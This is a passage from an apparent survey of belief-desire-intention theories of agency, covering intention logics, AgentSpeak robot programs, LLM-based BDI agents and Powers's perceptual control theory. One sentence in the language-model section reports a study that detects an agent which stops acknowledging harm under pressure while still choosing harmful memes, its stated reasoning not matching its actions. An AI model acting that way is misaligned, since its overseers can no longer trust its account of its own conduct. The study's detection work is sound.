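How goal worlds must relate to belief worlds is a separate question. Cohen and Levesque impose *realism*, which requires every goal world to be a belief world. As a result, anything the agent believes becomes a goal, including the fact that the sun will rise. Rao and Georgeff impose *strong realism*, which requires every belief world to contain a goal world as a pruned version of itself but allows additional goal worlds that match no belief world. They relate intention worlds to goal worlds in the same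 way. Sadek proposed *weak realism*, which requires only that at least one world be both a belief world and a goal world. (The names vary: Meyer and colleagues use "strong realism" for Cohen and Levesque's constraint.)

In the dentist case, strong realism requires a goal world in which the filling hurts, because it hurts in all of the woman's belief worlds. But she can have another goal world in which the filling is painless. She has the filling in both worlds and pain in only one, so the filling is a goal and the pain is not. The same holds for her intention worlds. This works even if she remains certain all her life that fillings hurt. Including something she believes impossible in her goal worlds makes sense if those worlds describe what would satisfy her.

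Strong realism is too demanding in another way, because it stops agents from intending things they are not sure will be possible, which people often do. Suppose the woman at the hotel thinks there may be a bus strike, so that no branch of one of her belief worlds contains a bus. Her goal worlds must include a pruned version of that world, and pruning can't add a bus. Taking the bus is therefore not true in all her goal worlds, so she can't intend it. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics*, accept that their first logic models only a weak form of Bratman's asymmetry thesis, and they look for a way to combine the strengths of that logic with those of Cohen and Levesque's.

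| Constraint | If she is sure the filling will hurt, must pain be a goal? | If there may be a strike, can taking the bus be a goal? |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Yes | Yes |
| Strong realism | No | No |
| Weak realism | No | Yes |

Weak realism gives the right answer in both cases, but blocking the inference to pain also blocks an inference that Bratman wants. The woman believes that she can't have a filling without opening her mouth, so if she plans rationally and intends to have the filling, she should also intend to open her mouth. The logic represents both opening her mouth and the pain only as things she believes always accompany a filling, so it allows her to intend the filling without intending either. Separating means from side effects requires information about which events contribute to the filling, which these constraints don't include.

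### Three kinds of commitment

Cohen and Levesque build persistence into what an intention is. Rao and Georgeff instead add rules for when an agent gives an intention up, so that different agents can have the same kind of intention and hold on to it differently. They define three strategies for an agent who intends that p will inevitably come about:

- **Blind commitment:** she keeps the intention until she believes p.
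- **Single-minded commitment:** she keeps it until she believes p or no longer believes that p is an option.
- **Open-minded commitment:** she keeps it until she believes p or no longer has p as a goal.

In symbols, single-minded commitment is

`INTEND(inevitable ◇p) → inevitable[INTEND(inevitable ◇p) U (BEL(p) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇p))]`

The blind version leaves out the last condition, and the open-minded version replaces it with `¬GOAL(optional ◇p)`.

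Suppose the woman at the hotel intends to take the six o'clock bus. If she is a single-minded agent, she drops the intention when she learns that the bus is cancelled. But if a friend offers her a lift and she loses all interest in the bus, she still takes the bus because it is still running. An open-minded agent drops the intention in both cases. She gives up the cancelled bus because strong realism doesn't let her keep a goal that she believes is out of reach.

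Under the same constraint, an agent who intends to take the bus must believe that taking it is an option. A blindly committed agent keeps this intention until she believes she has taken the bus, so she can never accept that it is cancelled. A designer who wanted the agent to be merely stubborn would need a weaker link between intention and belief.

Rao and Georgeff also assume that an agent eventually gives up every intention, so a blindly committed agent will eventually believe that she has succeeded, and she will have succeeded if her beliefs are true. They acknowledge that this result doesn't depend on her acting on her intentions, a point close to Singh's objection to Cohen and Levesque. They therefore prove another theorem, for a single-minded agent who does only what she intends and who, after each action, still believes what she expected to believe. She will come to believe that she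 has achieved her aim, and she will achieve it if her beliefs are true.

An agent can also mix strategies, for example by being open-minded about ends and single-minded about means. She could then give up going home on Sunday if she stopped wanting to, but as long as she still intended to go, she wouldn't reconsider taking the bus.

### The Humean reply

A Humean can accept everything Bratman says about planning and still deny that it requires a third kind of state. As Petersson states the view, intentions and decisions either reduce to beliefs and desires or belong to another level of explanation. On the simplest version, intending to take the bus is wanting to take it more than anything incompatible with it, and believing that one can.

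The case of the two routes counts against this version. Before the woman decides, she wants the bus and the cab equally. The Humean can say that deciding strengthened her desire for the bus. If so, she should favor the bus if her friend persuades her to think again before she has made any arrangements. But she might still find the two equally good and toss a coin. Her decision made her less ready to reopen the question, but it didn't give the bus any more weight once she did.

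A better version of the Humean view describes an intention as a *settled* desire and explains the settling by further desires and beliefs. An agent might look up the bus timetable because she wants to avoid going over the same question twice and believes that she has already chosen the bus. The Humean still has to explain what choosing the bus consisted in, since her belief is about that choice. Bratman also holds that people usually stick with their decisions out of habit, without thinking about the benefits. A Humean can put such habits at another level of explanation, as Petersson allows, but the habits would then explain much of what Bratman introduced intentions to explain.

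Cohen and Levesque define intention in terms of belief, goal, action and time, which Meyer and colleagues find surprising because Bratman argued against such a reduction. The definition supports the Humean less than it may seem to, because the goals it uses are already chosen. The woman's goal worlds all contain the bus, although she would like the cab just as much. The definition therefore reduces the persistence of an intention to those other terms but assumes the choice itself.

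The Humean theory of motivation is compatible with planning agents needing intentions. Bratman assumes that practical rationality is ultimately about satisfying rational desires, and he thinks intentions matter because planning helps satisfy those desires. He doesn't need to claim that an intention could motivate someone who had no desires. Sinhababu's claim that an action requires only a desire and a means-end belief can also still hold for actions that need no planning, such as kicking a table in anger.

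His case for a separate state is strongest for agents that can't constantly recalculate everything. Suppose two programs with the same credences and utilities have both picked the bus. One stores "take the bus" and reopens the question only after a large change. The other compares every option again each minute. When the cab's expected utility rises to 8.5, the first program stays with the bus and the second switches to the cab. A Humean can reply that the second program would also stay with the bus if its utilities included the drawbacks of changing plans, as they should. But it would still have to repeat the comparison each minute, which the first program avoids by storing its decision.

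## Programs built from beliefs, desires and intentions

Working programs that stored their decisions came before the logics of intention. In the mid-1980s, Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky built the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS) at the research institute SRI International. It kept a database of beliefs, a set of current goals, a library of ready-made plans and a record of the plans it had adopted. *BDI Agents* (Rao and Georgeff, 1995) lists uses of PRS and its successor dMARS in space shuttle diagnosis, telecommunications and air-combat simulation. In 1996 Anand Rao condensed the two systems into a small programming language, AgentSpeak(L). Jason, an interpreter written in Java, runs an extended version of the language. Programmers still use Jason for robots such as the one in *An Extended BDI Case Study Toward Campus Mail Delivery*.

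### The interpreter cycle

A plan in AgentSpeak(L) has three parts:

`triggering event : context <- body`

The triggering event is a change that can set the plan off, the context is a condition on the agent's beliefs, and the body is a list of actions and further goals. A plus sign marks something new and an exclamation mark marks a goal, so `+!clean(kitchen)` is the event of acquiring the goal of cleaning the kitchen. The interpreter repeats these steps:

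1. Read the sensors.
2. Update the *belief base*, a list of facts that the program treats as true.
3. Raise an event for each changed belief and each new goal, and pick one event to handle.
4. Find the *relevant* plans, whose triggering event matches this one.
5. Keep the *applicable* plans, whose context is true according to the belief base.
6. Commit to one of them, which makes it an intention.
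7. Run the next step of one intention.

A program can go through this cycle without having any goals. Embedded-BDI's *vacuum cleaner example* describes a robot that moves among four squares and senses its position and whether its square is dirty. The simplest of Jason's *exercise answers* controls such a robot with five plans. The plan `+dirty <- suck` cleans a square, and the other four, such as `+pos(1) <- right`, move the robot on from each square. Like McCarthy's one-rule program, this program contains no representation of the result it produces. The robot sometimes leaves dirt behind and then tries to clean a square that is already clean, because arriving at a dirty square raises two events, and if the interpreter handles the position event first, the robot moves on before it sucks.

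### A robot with a goal

Now suppose a household robot is in the hall when its owner asks it to clean the kitchen. Its belief base contains two facts:

`pos(hall)`

`open(door)`

The second is left over from this morning, when the kitchen door was open. Someone has since shut it, and the robot can't see the door from where it is. It has two plans:

P1: `+!clean(kitchen) : open(door) <- go(door); go(kitchen); suck.`

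P2: `-!clean(kitchen) : not open(door) <- go(dining_room); go(kitchen); suck.`

The new goal triggers P1. The minus sign in P2 means a plan for the goal has failed, and `not open(door)` means the belief base doesn't contain `open(door)`. P2 sends the robot around through the dining room.

| Cycle | Beliefs after sensing | Event | Plan | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `pos(hall)`, `open(door)` | `+!clean(kitchen)` | P1 is applicable and becomes an intention | `go(door)` succeeds |
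| 2 | `pos(door)` | `-open(door)` | No plan is relevant, so P1 continues | `go(kitchen)` fails |
| 3 | `pos(door)` | `-!clean(kitchen)` | P2 replaces P1 | `go(dining_room)` succeeds |

In the second cycle, the robot tries to go through a door that it no longer believes is open. The interpreter checks a plan's context only when it chooses the plan, so the robot continues with P1 after losing the belief that made it applicable. A programmer could prevent this by adding a plan triggered by `-open(door)` that drops the intention.

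The trace also illustrates the causal reading of direction of fit. The shut door causes the program to drop a belief, but the goal remains and leads to a second attempt. P1 and P2 function as means-end beliefs because each links some actions to a clean kitchen. Rao and Georgeff likewise describe plans as a special form of belief.

### Desires without strength or origin

The robot's desire is a *goal event*, which triggers a stored plan but has no strength. If the robot also acquires the goal `!charge`, nothing in the two goals indicates which matters more. Jason normally handles events in the order they arrive, but the programmer can supply another rule.

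Rao and Georgeff derive the possible worlds in their theory from a decision tree. For example, the tree for a woman choosing whether to take an umbrella has a chance fork between rain and dry weather. Removing the fork leaves a wet world and a dry one, and in each she can take the umbrella or leave it. The probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7 belong to her beliefs, and the payoffs of 6, 0, 8 and 10 belong to her desires. Taking the umbrella maximises expected utility, so her intention worlds keep only the branches on which she takes it.

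Rao and Georgeff then replace the numbers with yes-or-no values, partly because designers often can't estimate the numbers well. The resulting logic can still represent her intention to take the umbrella, but it no longer includes the 7.4 and 7.0 that explain it. AgentSpeak(L) also has no general procedure for comparing desires before an agent commits to some of them.

The robot has no reason for wanting a clean kitchen either. That goal came from the owner, and other goals come from the programmer or from the body of another plan. Some architectures generate their own motives, as a later section describes. Rao and Georgeff even allow a system to work out its objectives whenever it needs them instead of storing them, but they think it has to store beliefs, because it can't sense its whole environment at once.

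The robot also does not meet Smith's definition of desire, on which an agent is disposed to do whatever it believes is likely to bring about what it wants. If the robot learned that the kitchen window was open, it would not use that information, because no stored plan mentions windows. The function-based variant is easier to satisfy, since the programmer designed the goal event to produce cleaning.

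### Conditions to reach and procedures to run

As written, `!clean(kitchen)` is a *procedural* goal, which names a procedure to run. The interpreter counts it as achieved when the last step of the plan succeeds. If the robot's dust bag is full and `suck` runs without picking anything up, the interpreter still drops the goal, although the kitchen is dirty. A *declarative* goal names a condition to reach and counts as achieved only when the agent believes the condition is true.

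Programmers can build declarative goals out of ordinary plans. They first add a plan for the case in which there is nothing to do:

`+!clean(kitchen) : clean(kitchen) <- true.`

They then end P1 and P2 with `?clean(kitchen)`, a test that fails unless the belief base contains that fact. Another plan can respond to the failure by posting the goal again. But with a full dust bag, the robot would clean the same floor forever, so it also needs a condition for giving up. The commitment strategies in the previous section address this problem.

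The declarative version is closer to a desire, because the goal depends on whether the world fits it. The robot still judges that fit from its beliefs, so a faulty dirt sensor could end the goal too early. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (2026) builds goal conditions into extended versions of Jason and ASTRA, a similar language. In its example, an agent invites bids for a task and has a sub-goal to collect them. Rules inside the plan respond to each answer, and the sub-goal ends when enough answers have arrived.

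### The gap between the logics and the code

Rao and Georgeff considered running an agent directly on a BDI logic with a theorem prover, a program that derives whatever follows from a set of formulas. They rejected the idea because a proof might take arbitrarily long, and the agent can't respond to its surroundings while it is still reasoning. A designer could still use a theorem prover offline to check how an agent would behave.

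Their practical system makes three simplifications. It represents only beliefs about the current state of the world, as separate facts without "or" or "if". It stores information about means and options as plans. It represents an intention as a stack of plans, with the plan for each sub-goal on top of the plan that created that sub-goal.

These choices leave out much of what the logics describe. The household robot can't believe that either the door or the window is open, and it has no beliefs about possible futures. In the logic, a single-minded agent drops an intention once it no longer believes that success is possible. The robot can't represent that belief, so it treats a failed step as a sign that something is wrong.

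The simplifications also make the program more realistic in one way, because an agent in the logic believes everything that follows from its beliefs, which no person or computer could manage. *Engineering AgentSpeak(L)* tries to connect the logic and the programs by starting from the language and giving a formal model of it. It adds to Rao's account and identifies some omissions in it. A proof about that model applies to programs in AgentSpeak(L), but it doesn't show that they satisfy the earlier logics.

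### How often to reconsider

The robot reconsiders its plan only when a step fails. OASIS, an air-traffic system on trial at Sydney airport in 1995, used a more careful rule. It ran up to seventy or eighty agents at once, including one for each arriving aircraft and a sequencer that chose the landing order. The sequencer kept that order until all the aircraft had landed or it no longer believed that the next one could meet its assigned time. Rao and Georgeff point out that classical decision theory would require a new calculation after any change in the wind, even if every aircraft could still land on time.

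David Kinny and Georgeff had tested the value of such commitment in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991). They used a simplified version of Tileworld, a simulated grid with obstacles, where an agent scores points by reaching holes before they vanish. They measured an agent's *effectiveness* as the points it scored divided by the points available. They varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent, how long planning took, and how much of a plan the agent carried out before planning again. A *bold* agent finished its plan before reconsidering, while a *cautious* one reconsidered after every step.

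Suppose an agent must reach a hole eight moves away, where each move takes one unit of time and making a plan takes four. A bold agent plans once and arrives after 4 + 8 = 12 units. A cautious agent plans before every move and arrives after 8 × (4 + 1) = 40, by which time the hole may have gone. If planning takes only one unit, the times fall to 9 and 16. But if the hole vanishes after the third move, the bold agent wastes five more moves on it, while the cautious agent can turn to another hole.

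In the experiments, bold agents were more effective when the world changed slowly, because cautious agents spent time confirming plans that were still good. When the world changed quickly, cautious agents tended to do better if planning took little time, because they could abandon plans that could no longer succeed and take new opportunities. Agents could also do better than purely bold ones by reconsidering their plans when something relevant happened, such as the disappearance of the hole they were heading for.

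These results support Bratman's view of habits of reconsidering, since the best habit depended on the agent's circumstances. But the experiments leave out much of what makes reconsidering hard for people, because the agents had only one kind of goal and could easily tell when a hole had disappeared.

### What machine learning has replaced

In AgentSpeak(L), a programmer writes the plans by hand. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) reviews 98 works in which a learned model performs part of the agent's reasoning cycle. Of these, 46 use machine learning to represent beliefs and 62 use it for planning, with 81 doing one or both. Only three use it to decide which desires to adopt as intentions, and none use it to generate the options an agent chooses from. Half of the works rely on large language models (LLMs). Only 25 works let the model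 keep learning while the agent runs.

Desires get much less attention. According to the review's text, six works use machine learning to represent them, but its table lists fifteen. In nine of those fifteen, the desires are only implicit, encoded as numerical vectors inside a model. The same is true of intentions in ten of the seventeen works listed for them. People cannot read such a system's goals directly, as they can with `!clean(kitchen)`.

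These figures need careful interpretation because the review includes many agents whose designers never described them in BDI terms. Several of the networks listed under desires also model what *another* agent wants, which is different from having a goal that guides their own actions.

*The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach and makes the states more explicit. In computing, an *ontology* is a formal vocabulary for describing things and their relations. This one is meant to let people answer eighteen questions about an agent, including which beliefs motivated a desire, which desire an intention fulfils and when each state began and ended. The first question has no answer for the household robot, because its goal came without any supporting beliefs. Zuppiroli and colleagues tried the ontology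 with language models and in SEMAS, a reasoning platform that translates between web data and an agent's beliefs. Such a record makes an agent's states easier to query, but someone still has to supply the desires or a rule that produces them.

### Language models with explicit beliefs and goals

Language models can help when a BDI program has no suitable plan. Ciatto and colleagues (2025) extended AgentSpeak(L) so that a language model can write new plans while the agent runs. The household robot might then get a plan that uses the open window. A BDI program can also give a language model information. *astra-langchain4j* (2026) describes a library that connects language models to ASTRA. Its "BeliefRAG" mechanism searches the agent's beliefs for information to add to a prompt.

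Explicit beliefs seem to help language-model agents most on tasks that are hard for them. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) gave agents a store of beliefs that they could query and a way to simulate the results of actions. Agents with both did better than the basic agent in every case tested. The gains were small on easier tasks, where a large enough model may be able to keep track of the situation without a separate store.

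Other systems use belief, desire and intention as labels for pieces of text. *From Blueprint to Reality* (2026) simulates how people adopt technology by giving a language model a description of each person's beliefs, desires and intentions, with desires such as mastering the technology or gaining the family's recognition. In *MemeEconomy* (2026), agents choose memes to post and write down a belief, a desire and an intention in each round. The researchers compare these statements with the choices, for example to detect an agent that stops acknowledging harm under pressure but keeps choosing harmful memes. They treat the statements as evidence about behaviour rather than a record of the model's thinking, because language models often rationalise after the fact.

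An explicit goal can make an agent easier to work with. In a study by Margarita Radeva and Rafael Cardoso, listed in the *Programme* for EMAS's May 2026 workshop on engineering multi-agent systems, people played the cooperative cooking game Overcooked with different artificial partners. A BDI agent collaborated better than agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, and players found its behaviour more predictable and its intentions easier to interpret.

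*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) reports how well language-model agents perform without a BDI interpreter. The researchers set fifty tasks, ten of them impossible, and checked every action against a formal model of the task. The agents saw only ordinary-language descriptions, which GPT-5 had generated from the formal models and the researchers had checked. Across 1,800 episodes with four language models, six ways of prompting and three agent architectures, the best combination solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it had to produce a complete plan in advance. When agents acted step by step, none solved more than 40%.

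Acting step by step should have been no harder, because an agent could look up the task, make the same plan in advance and then carry it out. It also had enough calls to check its surroundings before every action. For a task whose shortest solution took ten actions, the limit was 30 calls, and looking up the task, checking before each action and submitting the result took 25. But the agents mostly acted without checking their surroundings. Trying an action that was impossible in the current state ended the episode, and most failed attempts ended this way.

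The agents recognised impossible tasks in fewer than 10% of episodes. Architectures that added a critic or a memory of past attempts did no better overall than a simpler one. The models tested included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which is several generations old, so newer models may well score higher. The weakness matters for intention because an agent that can't recognise an impossible goal has no good basis for dropping it. The household robot can't recognise impossible goals either, but it gives up when a step fails and it has no applicable plan left.

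## Desire as a target value in a feedback loop

The household robot in the previous section follows a stored plan and changes course only when a step fails. A feedback controller needs no plan. It continually compares what it senses with a target, called its *reference value*, and acts to reduce the difference. The *control error* is the reference value minus the sensed value. Some psychologists think that people and animals work this way, and that wanting something is having a reference value for it.

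### Purpose as the correction of error

In the early 1940s many scientists distrusted the idea of purpose because it seemed to let a future goal cause present behaviour. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) avoided this problem by defining behaviour as *teleological* if the difference between an object's present state and its goal controls what the object does. That difference exists now, so nothing has to act backwards in time. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on a device for predicting where an aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it.

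A torpedo that homes in on a ship meets the definition because signals from the ship correct its course. A clock does not meet it because, although its maker had a purpose, its hands are not moving towards a final state. A snake's strike at a frog has a goal, but it is too fast for the snake to adjust to the frog's movements, so Rosenblueth and his co-authors classed it as purposeful behaviour without feedback.

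Feedback can also make behaviour worse. If a machine that follows a moving light overshoots badly, it may overshoot further with each correction and miss the light. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water to drink, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills.

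In *Plans and the Structure of Behavior* (1960), the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram treated feedback as the basic element of behaviour. A carpenter driving in a nail follows their *test-operate-test-exit* unit, or TOTE. She tests whether the head is flush with the wood, hits the nail if it isn't, and tests again. Once it is flush, she exits. One unit can contain others. Hitting the nail, for example, consists of raising the hammer until it is high enough and then bringing it down until it strikes. A TOTE unit resembles a declarative goal in a BDI program, because such a goal ends when the agent believes a condition is true.

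### Powers's loop

William Powers started publishing his *perceptual control theory* in the same year. His loop has no exit and runs continuously. Powers, Abbott and colleagues, in *Perceptual Control Theory*, describe it with four equations:

p = Ki × Qi

e = r − p

Qo = Ko × e

Qi = Kf × Qo + Kd × D

For example, in a thermostat that varies a heater's output (many real thermostats only switch it on and off), Qi is the room temperature, p is the sensor's reading, r is the target and e is the control error. Qo is the amount of heating, and D is a disturbance, here the outdoor temperature. The four constants describe how strongly each part of the loop affects the next.

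Let Ko be 100 and the other constants 1, so that one unit of heating warms the room by one degree and an unheated room is as cold as the air outside. The target is 20°C and the outdoor temperature is −10°C. Substituting each equation into the next gives

p = 100 × (20 − p) − 10

101 × p = 1,990

p ≈ 19.7

The control error is about 0.3, and multiplying it by 100 gives 29.7 units of heating. The product Ki × Ko × Kf is the *loop gain*, G, and the general solution is

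p = (G × r + Ki × Kd × D) ÷ (1 + G)

A higher gain brings the reading closer to the target. With a gain of 4 instead of 100, the room would settle at only 14°C. The next table shows what happens with a gain of 100 if the weather or the target changes.

| Outdoors | Target | Sensed value | Heating |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 20 | 19.7 | 29.7 |
| −5 | 20 | 19.8 | 24.8 |
| −5 | 22 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

When the weather warms by five degrees, the heating falls by about five units and the reading hardly changes. If the heating had stayed at 29.7 units, the room would have reached 24.7°C. Powers concluded that an agent controls what it senses, varying its actions to keep that constant. What it senses can differ from the actual temperature. If the sensor reads five degrees too high, the reading still settles at about 19.8°C, but the room is at 14.8°C.

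Powers and his co-authors demonstrate the same point in people. A participant uses a computer mouse to move a white dot around a red rectangle. The program distorts the connection between mouse and dot, so tracing the rectangle requires moving the mouse in an almost perfect circle. Participants think they are moving the mouse in a rectangle, even after they learn otherwise.

The equations also imply that an observer can easily misread a controller. Someone who recorded only the weather and the heating would see a regular response to a stimulus, with each extra degree outdoors reducing the heating by 0.99 units. Doubling the gain would change this figure only to 0.995, so the relation between stimulus and response reveals the properties of the room and almost nothing about the thermostat. Powers and colleagues call this the "behavioral illusion" and think it led psychologists to mistake control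 systems for stimulus-response systems.

### Finding out what an agent controls

In this theory, explaining behaviour means finding the variable that the agent controls. In the *test for the controlled variable*, the researcher guesses which variable this is, disturbs it, and sees whether the agent cancels the disturbance. If the variable changes as much as it would have without the agent, the guess was wrong.

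Beavers that build a dam may want a deep pond, or they may want to silence the sound of running water. In a study that Powers and his co-authors cite, researchers played this sound through a loudspeaker, and the beavers piled mud on the loudspeaker. This result supports the second explanation, although the sound might trigger dam-building as a reflex. To rule out a reflex, one would want to know whether the beavers stop once the sound stops, and whether they try something else if mud doesn't muffle it.

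In a tracking experiment, a person uses a mouse to follow a moving target on a screen for one minute, and a computer then fits a feedback-loop model to the movements. In the run that Powers and his co-authors report, the person's distance from the target averaged 10% of the target's range. The model's distance from the person averaged 3.6%, so the model must have reproduced some of the person's mistakes. The best fit included a delay of about 133 milliseconds between seeing and moving, and removing the delay raised the model's average distance from the person to 6%. The fit is good, but the computer chose the model's parameters using the same run.

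A related experiment uses correlations to identify a person's goal. Three nearly unrelated disturbances make a ball on a screen drift from side to side, change shape and tilt. The mouse affects all three aspects equally. The participant secretly chooses one aspect to hold constant, and a computer almost always identifies it. The mouse's movements correlate more strongly with the other two aspects than with the chosen one.

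Suppose the participant is keeping the ball centred. The mouse movements cancel the sideways drift, so the ball's position hardly varies. The same movements also change the ball's shape and tilt, but they don't cancel the disturbances to these. If the disturbances are independent and equally large, and control is nearly perfect, the mouse's position will have a correlation of about 0.7 with both shape and tilt, which the participant is ignoring. An observer who assumed that the largest effect of the participant's actions was the goal would therefore pick the wrong one.

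Powers and his co-authors also apply the theory to rats that had to press a lever for all their food. The rats ate 20 to 25 grams a day whether a gram took 20 presses or 1,000, so their daily presses rose from about 500 to more than 20,000. A simple reinforcement theory, on which reward strengthens the behaviour that produced it, predicts fewer presses when each press yields less food. But the result doesn't favour control theory over decision theory, because a rat that assigned a very low utility to going hungry would also press more when each gram took more presses.

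### Loops that set targets for other loops

A thermostat's target comes from whoever turns the dial. In Powers's theory, a higher loop sets the target of a lower one. If a woman feels cold at 20°C, the loop that controls how warm she feels detects an error and raises the thermostat's target to 22°C. The thermostat then turns on the heating until the room reaches that temperature. Mary Powers (1994), in *Control Theory*, stresses that reference values, or targets, are not fixed, and that the loops that drive the muscles receive constantly changing ones.

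This arrangement explained how the brain can move muscles even though a spinal reflex automatically resists changes in their length. If the reflex is a control loop, the brain can change the loop's reference value, and the reflex then produces the movement without having to be overpowered or switched off.

Powers and his co-authors tentatively propose eleven levels, from the intensity of a sensation up to principles and "system concepts" such as a person's idea of society. The lower levels are based on physiology, but the higher ones come largely from sorting out everyday experience. For example, a man may press a doorbell to make it ring, and ring it to see his aunt. Describing this ordinary chain of means and ends as three loops is not by itself evidence that the brain contains three loops.

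Two loops conflict when they have different targets for the same variable. Suppose two machines that can both heat and cool control one room when it is −10°C outside. Each has a gain of 100, but one has a target of 20°C and the other a target of 24°C. The room settles at about 21.8°C, with the first machine cooling by 184 units while the second heats by 216. Real machines would reach their limits first, and neither would bring the room to its target. If the second machine had a gain of only 50, the room would settle at 21.1°C, closer to the first machine's target. Gain therefore resembles the strength of a desire, and Powers and his co-authors link it with a goal's importance.

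In decision theory, a utility maximiser takes a compromise only if it prefers the compromise to both extremes. But two loops with conflicting targets settle on a compromise even if it is worthless, as it would be for someone who wanted two jobs in different cities and moved to a village halfway between them. People sometimes get stuck like this. Powers and his co-authors give the example of a person who wants to leave an abusive partner but also to stay for the sake of the children. They argue that only a change in the higher loops that set the two targets can end such a conflict for good, and they have based a form of psychotherapy on this idea.

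### Feeling as a measure of progress

Powers's equations do not represent pleasure or displeasure. In *On the self-regulation of behavior* (1998), the psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier tried to explain these feelings with a second feedback loop, separate from the one that guides action. The second loop measures how fast the error in the first is shrinking and compares this rate with a target rate. In their account, progress faster than the target feels good, and slower progress feels bad.

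Suppose a woman has a hundred pages to write and expects to write four a day. She should be pleased if she writes six on the first day, even though 94 remain, and frustrated if she writes only one on a day when five remain, even though she has nearly finished. Because the second loop also reduces its own error, someone ahead of schedule will tend to ease off.

Strawson defines desire so that an agent is pleased when what she wants seems to be the case, whereas Carver and Scheier propose that she is pleased while she is getting closer to it. Their proposal explains why the pleasure of success often fades quickly, since an error that has reached zero can't keep shrinking. Lasting contentment is harder to explain this way, because a woman may enjoy living in her house for years without getting any closer to a goal.

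Carver and Scheier also hold that people's expectations of success affect whether they keep trying or give up. The simple loop has no belief about whether it will succeed, so a heater in a room with an open window keeps heating for as long as it has power.

### How well a loop represents belief and desire

In a feedback loop, the sensed value naturally corresponds to a belief and the reference value to a desire. This correspondence fits the causal reading of direction of fit well. When a room cools, the thermostat's sensed value changes but its reference value does not, and the difference between them makes the heater warm the room. A thermostat responding to a faulty sensor is similar to an agent acting on a false belief.

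But the loop has no counterpart to a means-end belief. Nothing in the thermostat represents that heating makes rooms warmer. If an electrician connected it to a cooler, it would cool a cold room, and cool it harder as the error grew. A person who saw the temperature fall would revise her belief about what the machine does. The thermostat also does not meet Smith's definition of desire, because it isn't disposed to do whatever it believes will warm the room. It can do only one thing, so it would not, for example, shut the window.

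Powers's theory does give living things a way to find new means, which he called *reorganisation*. If something vital, such as body temperature, stays away from its inherited target, the nervous system makes random changes to its own loops until the error shrinks. An animal could discover this way that pressing a lever brings food, without first believing that it might. Agents that look ahead also need predictions. In an example from the 1943 paper, a cat runs to where the mouse is going to be, so it has to predict the mouse's position as well as sense the current one. Powers's higher levels, which control plans and principles, presumably include beliefs about means too, but the loop equations don't describe them.

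Another difficulty is that a satisfied desire would disappear if desire were the error, since there is almost no error when the room is at its target. This fits the woman's desire for a cup of tea, which ends when she has drunk one, but not her desire to stay healthy, which continues while she is healthy. Identifying desire with the reference value avoids the problem for lasting desires, because the reference value stays at 20 when the room reaches 20, and the heater keeps the room at that temperature when the weather changes. To end the desire for tea, a higher loop would have to remove the target once she had drunk enough, or the loop itself would need an exit, as a TOTE unit has.

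Some desires have no set point. A person who wants to be rich may have no sum in mind above which she would start giving money away, but a feedback loop corrects an excess as readily as a shortfall. An impossibly high target would leave her with a permanent, enormous error, and it would not represent how much leisure she would give up for another $1,000. A utility function can easily represent both this trade-off and a desire with no upper limit. Fears are also hard to model as targets, because someone who dreads becoming like her father wants to get away from a state and may have no particular destination. Carver and Scheier allow for loops that enlarge a discrepancy instead of reducing it. Such a loop would drive her ever further from her father's example unless an ordinary loop limited it.

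### People who raise their own targets

Albert Bandura and Edwin Locke, in *Negative self-efficacy and goal effects revisited* (2003), object that reducing discrepancies is only part of motivation. People also create discrepancies by adopting challenging goals. A runner who has met her target of 50 minutes for ten kilometres has no error left to reduce, but she may create a new one by setting herself a target of 48.

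A control theorist can answer that a higher loop raised the target. Perhaps the runner controls her perception of how good a runner she is, and 50 minutes no longer seems good. This answer works formally, but it raises the same question about the higher loop, which also needs a target. Similarly, Sinhababu holds that reasoning can produce a new desire only from an existing one, and his opponents complain that a Humean can always suppose a hidden desire. Powers's test partly answers this complaint. If the runner's real aim is to be faster than her friends, then learning that they have all slowed down should make her less interested in 48 minutes.

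The dispute with Bandura and Locke also concerned *self-efficacy*, a person's belief that she can succeed at a task. They hold that it improves motivation and performance. The psychologist Jeffrey Vancouver used control theory to predict that it can do the opposite. Suppose a student wants 80% in an exam. If she thinks she would get 60% today, her error is 20 points and she studies hard. If she thinks she would get 75%, her error is only 5 points and she studies less, even if her estimate is wrong.

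*The changing signs in the relationships among self-efficacy, personal goals, and performance* (Vancouver, Thompson and Williams, 2001) tested this with 56 students playing Mastermind, a game in which players deduce a hidden pattern of colours from feedback on their guesses. It compared each student's games with one another and found that higher self-efficacy tended to come before worse performance. *Two studies examining the negative effect of self-efficacy on performance* (Vancouver, Thompson and colleagues, 2002) used further experiments to confirm that self-efficacy was the cause. Outside the laboratory, *When self-efficacy negatively relates to motivation and performance in a learning context* (Vancouver and Kendall, 2006) followed 63 students through five exams and found that when a student felt more capable than usual, motivation and marks tended to be lower.

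Bandura and Locke replied in 2003 that nine meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, contradict the findings published in 2001 and 2002. Bandura later also criticized the methods. He regarded Mastermind as a guessing game and pointed out that the researchers never measured the discrepancy that was supposed to reduce effort. In *Response to Bandura*, Vancouver answers that players who felt more capable on average also did better on average, with a correlation of 0.54. That alone would not rule out luck, because lucky players would gain confidence too. His better evidence is that performance depended largely on how well players used the feedback from earlier guesses. He also says that feedback loops mostly operate outside awareness, so asking people about the discrepancy would probably reveal little. This may be true, but the central step of his explanation still lacks direct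 evidence.

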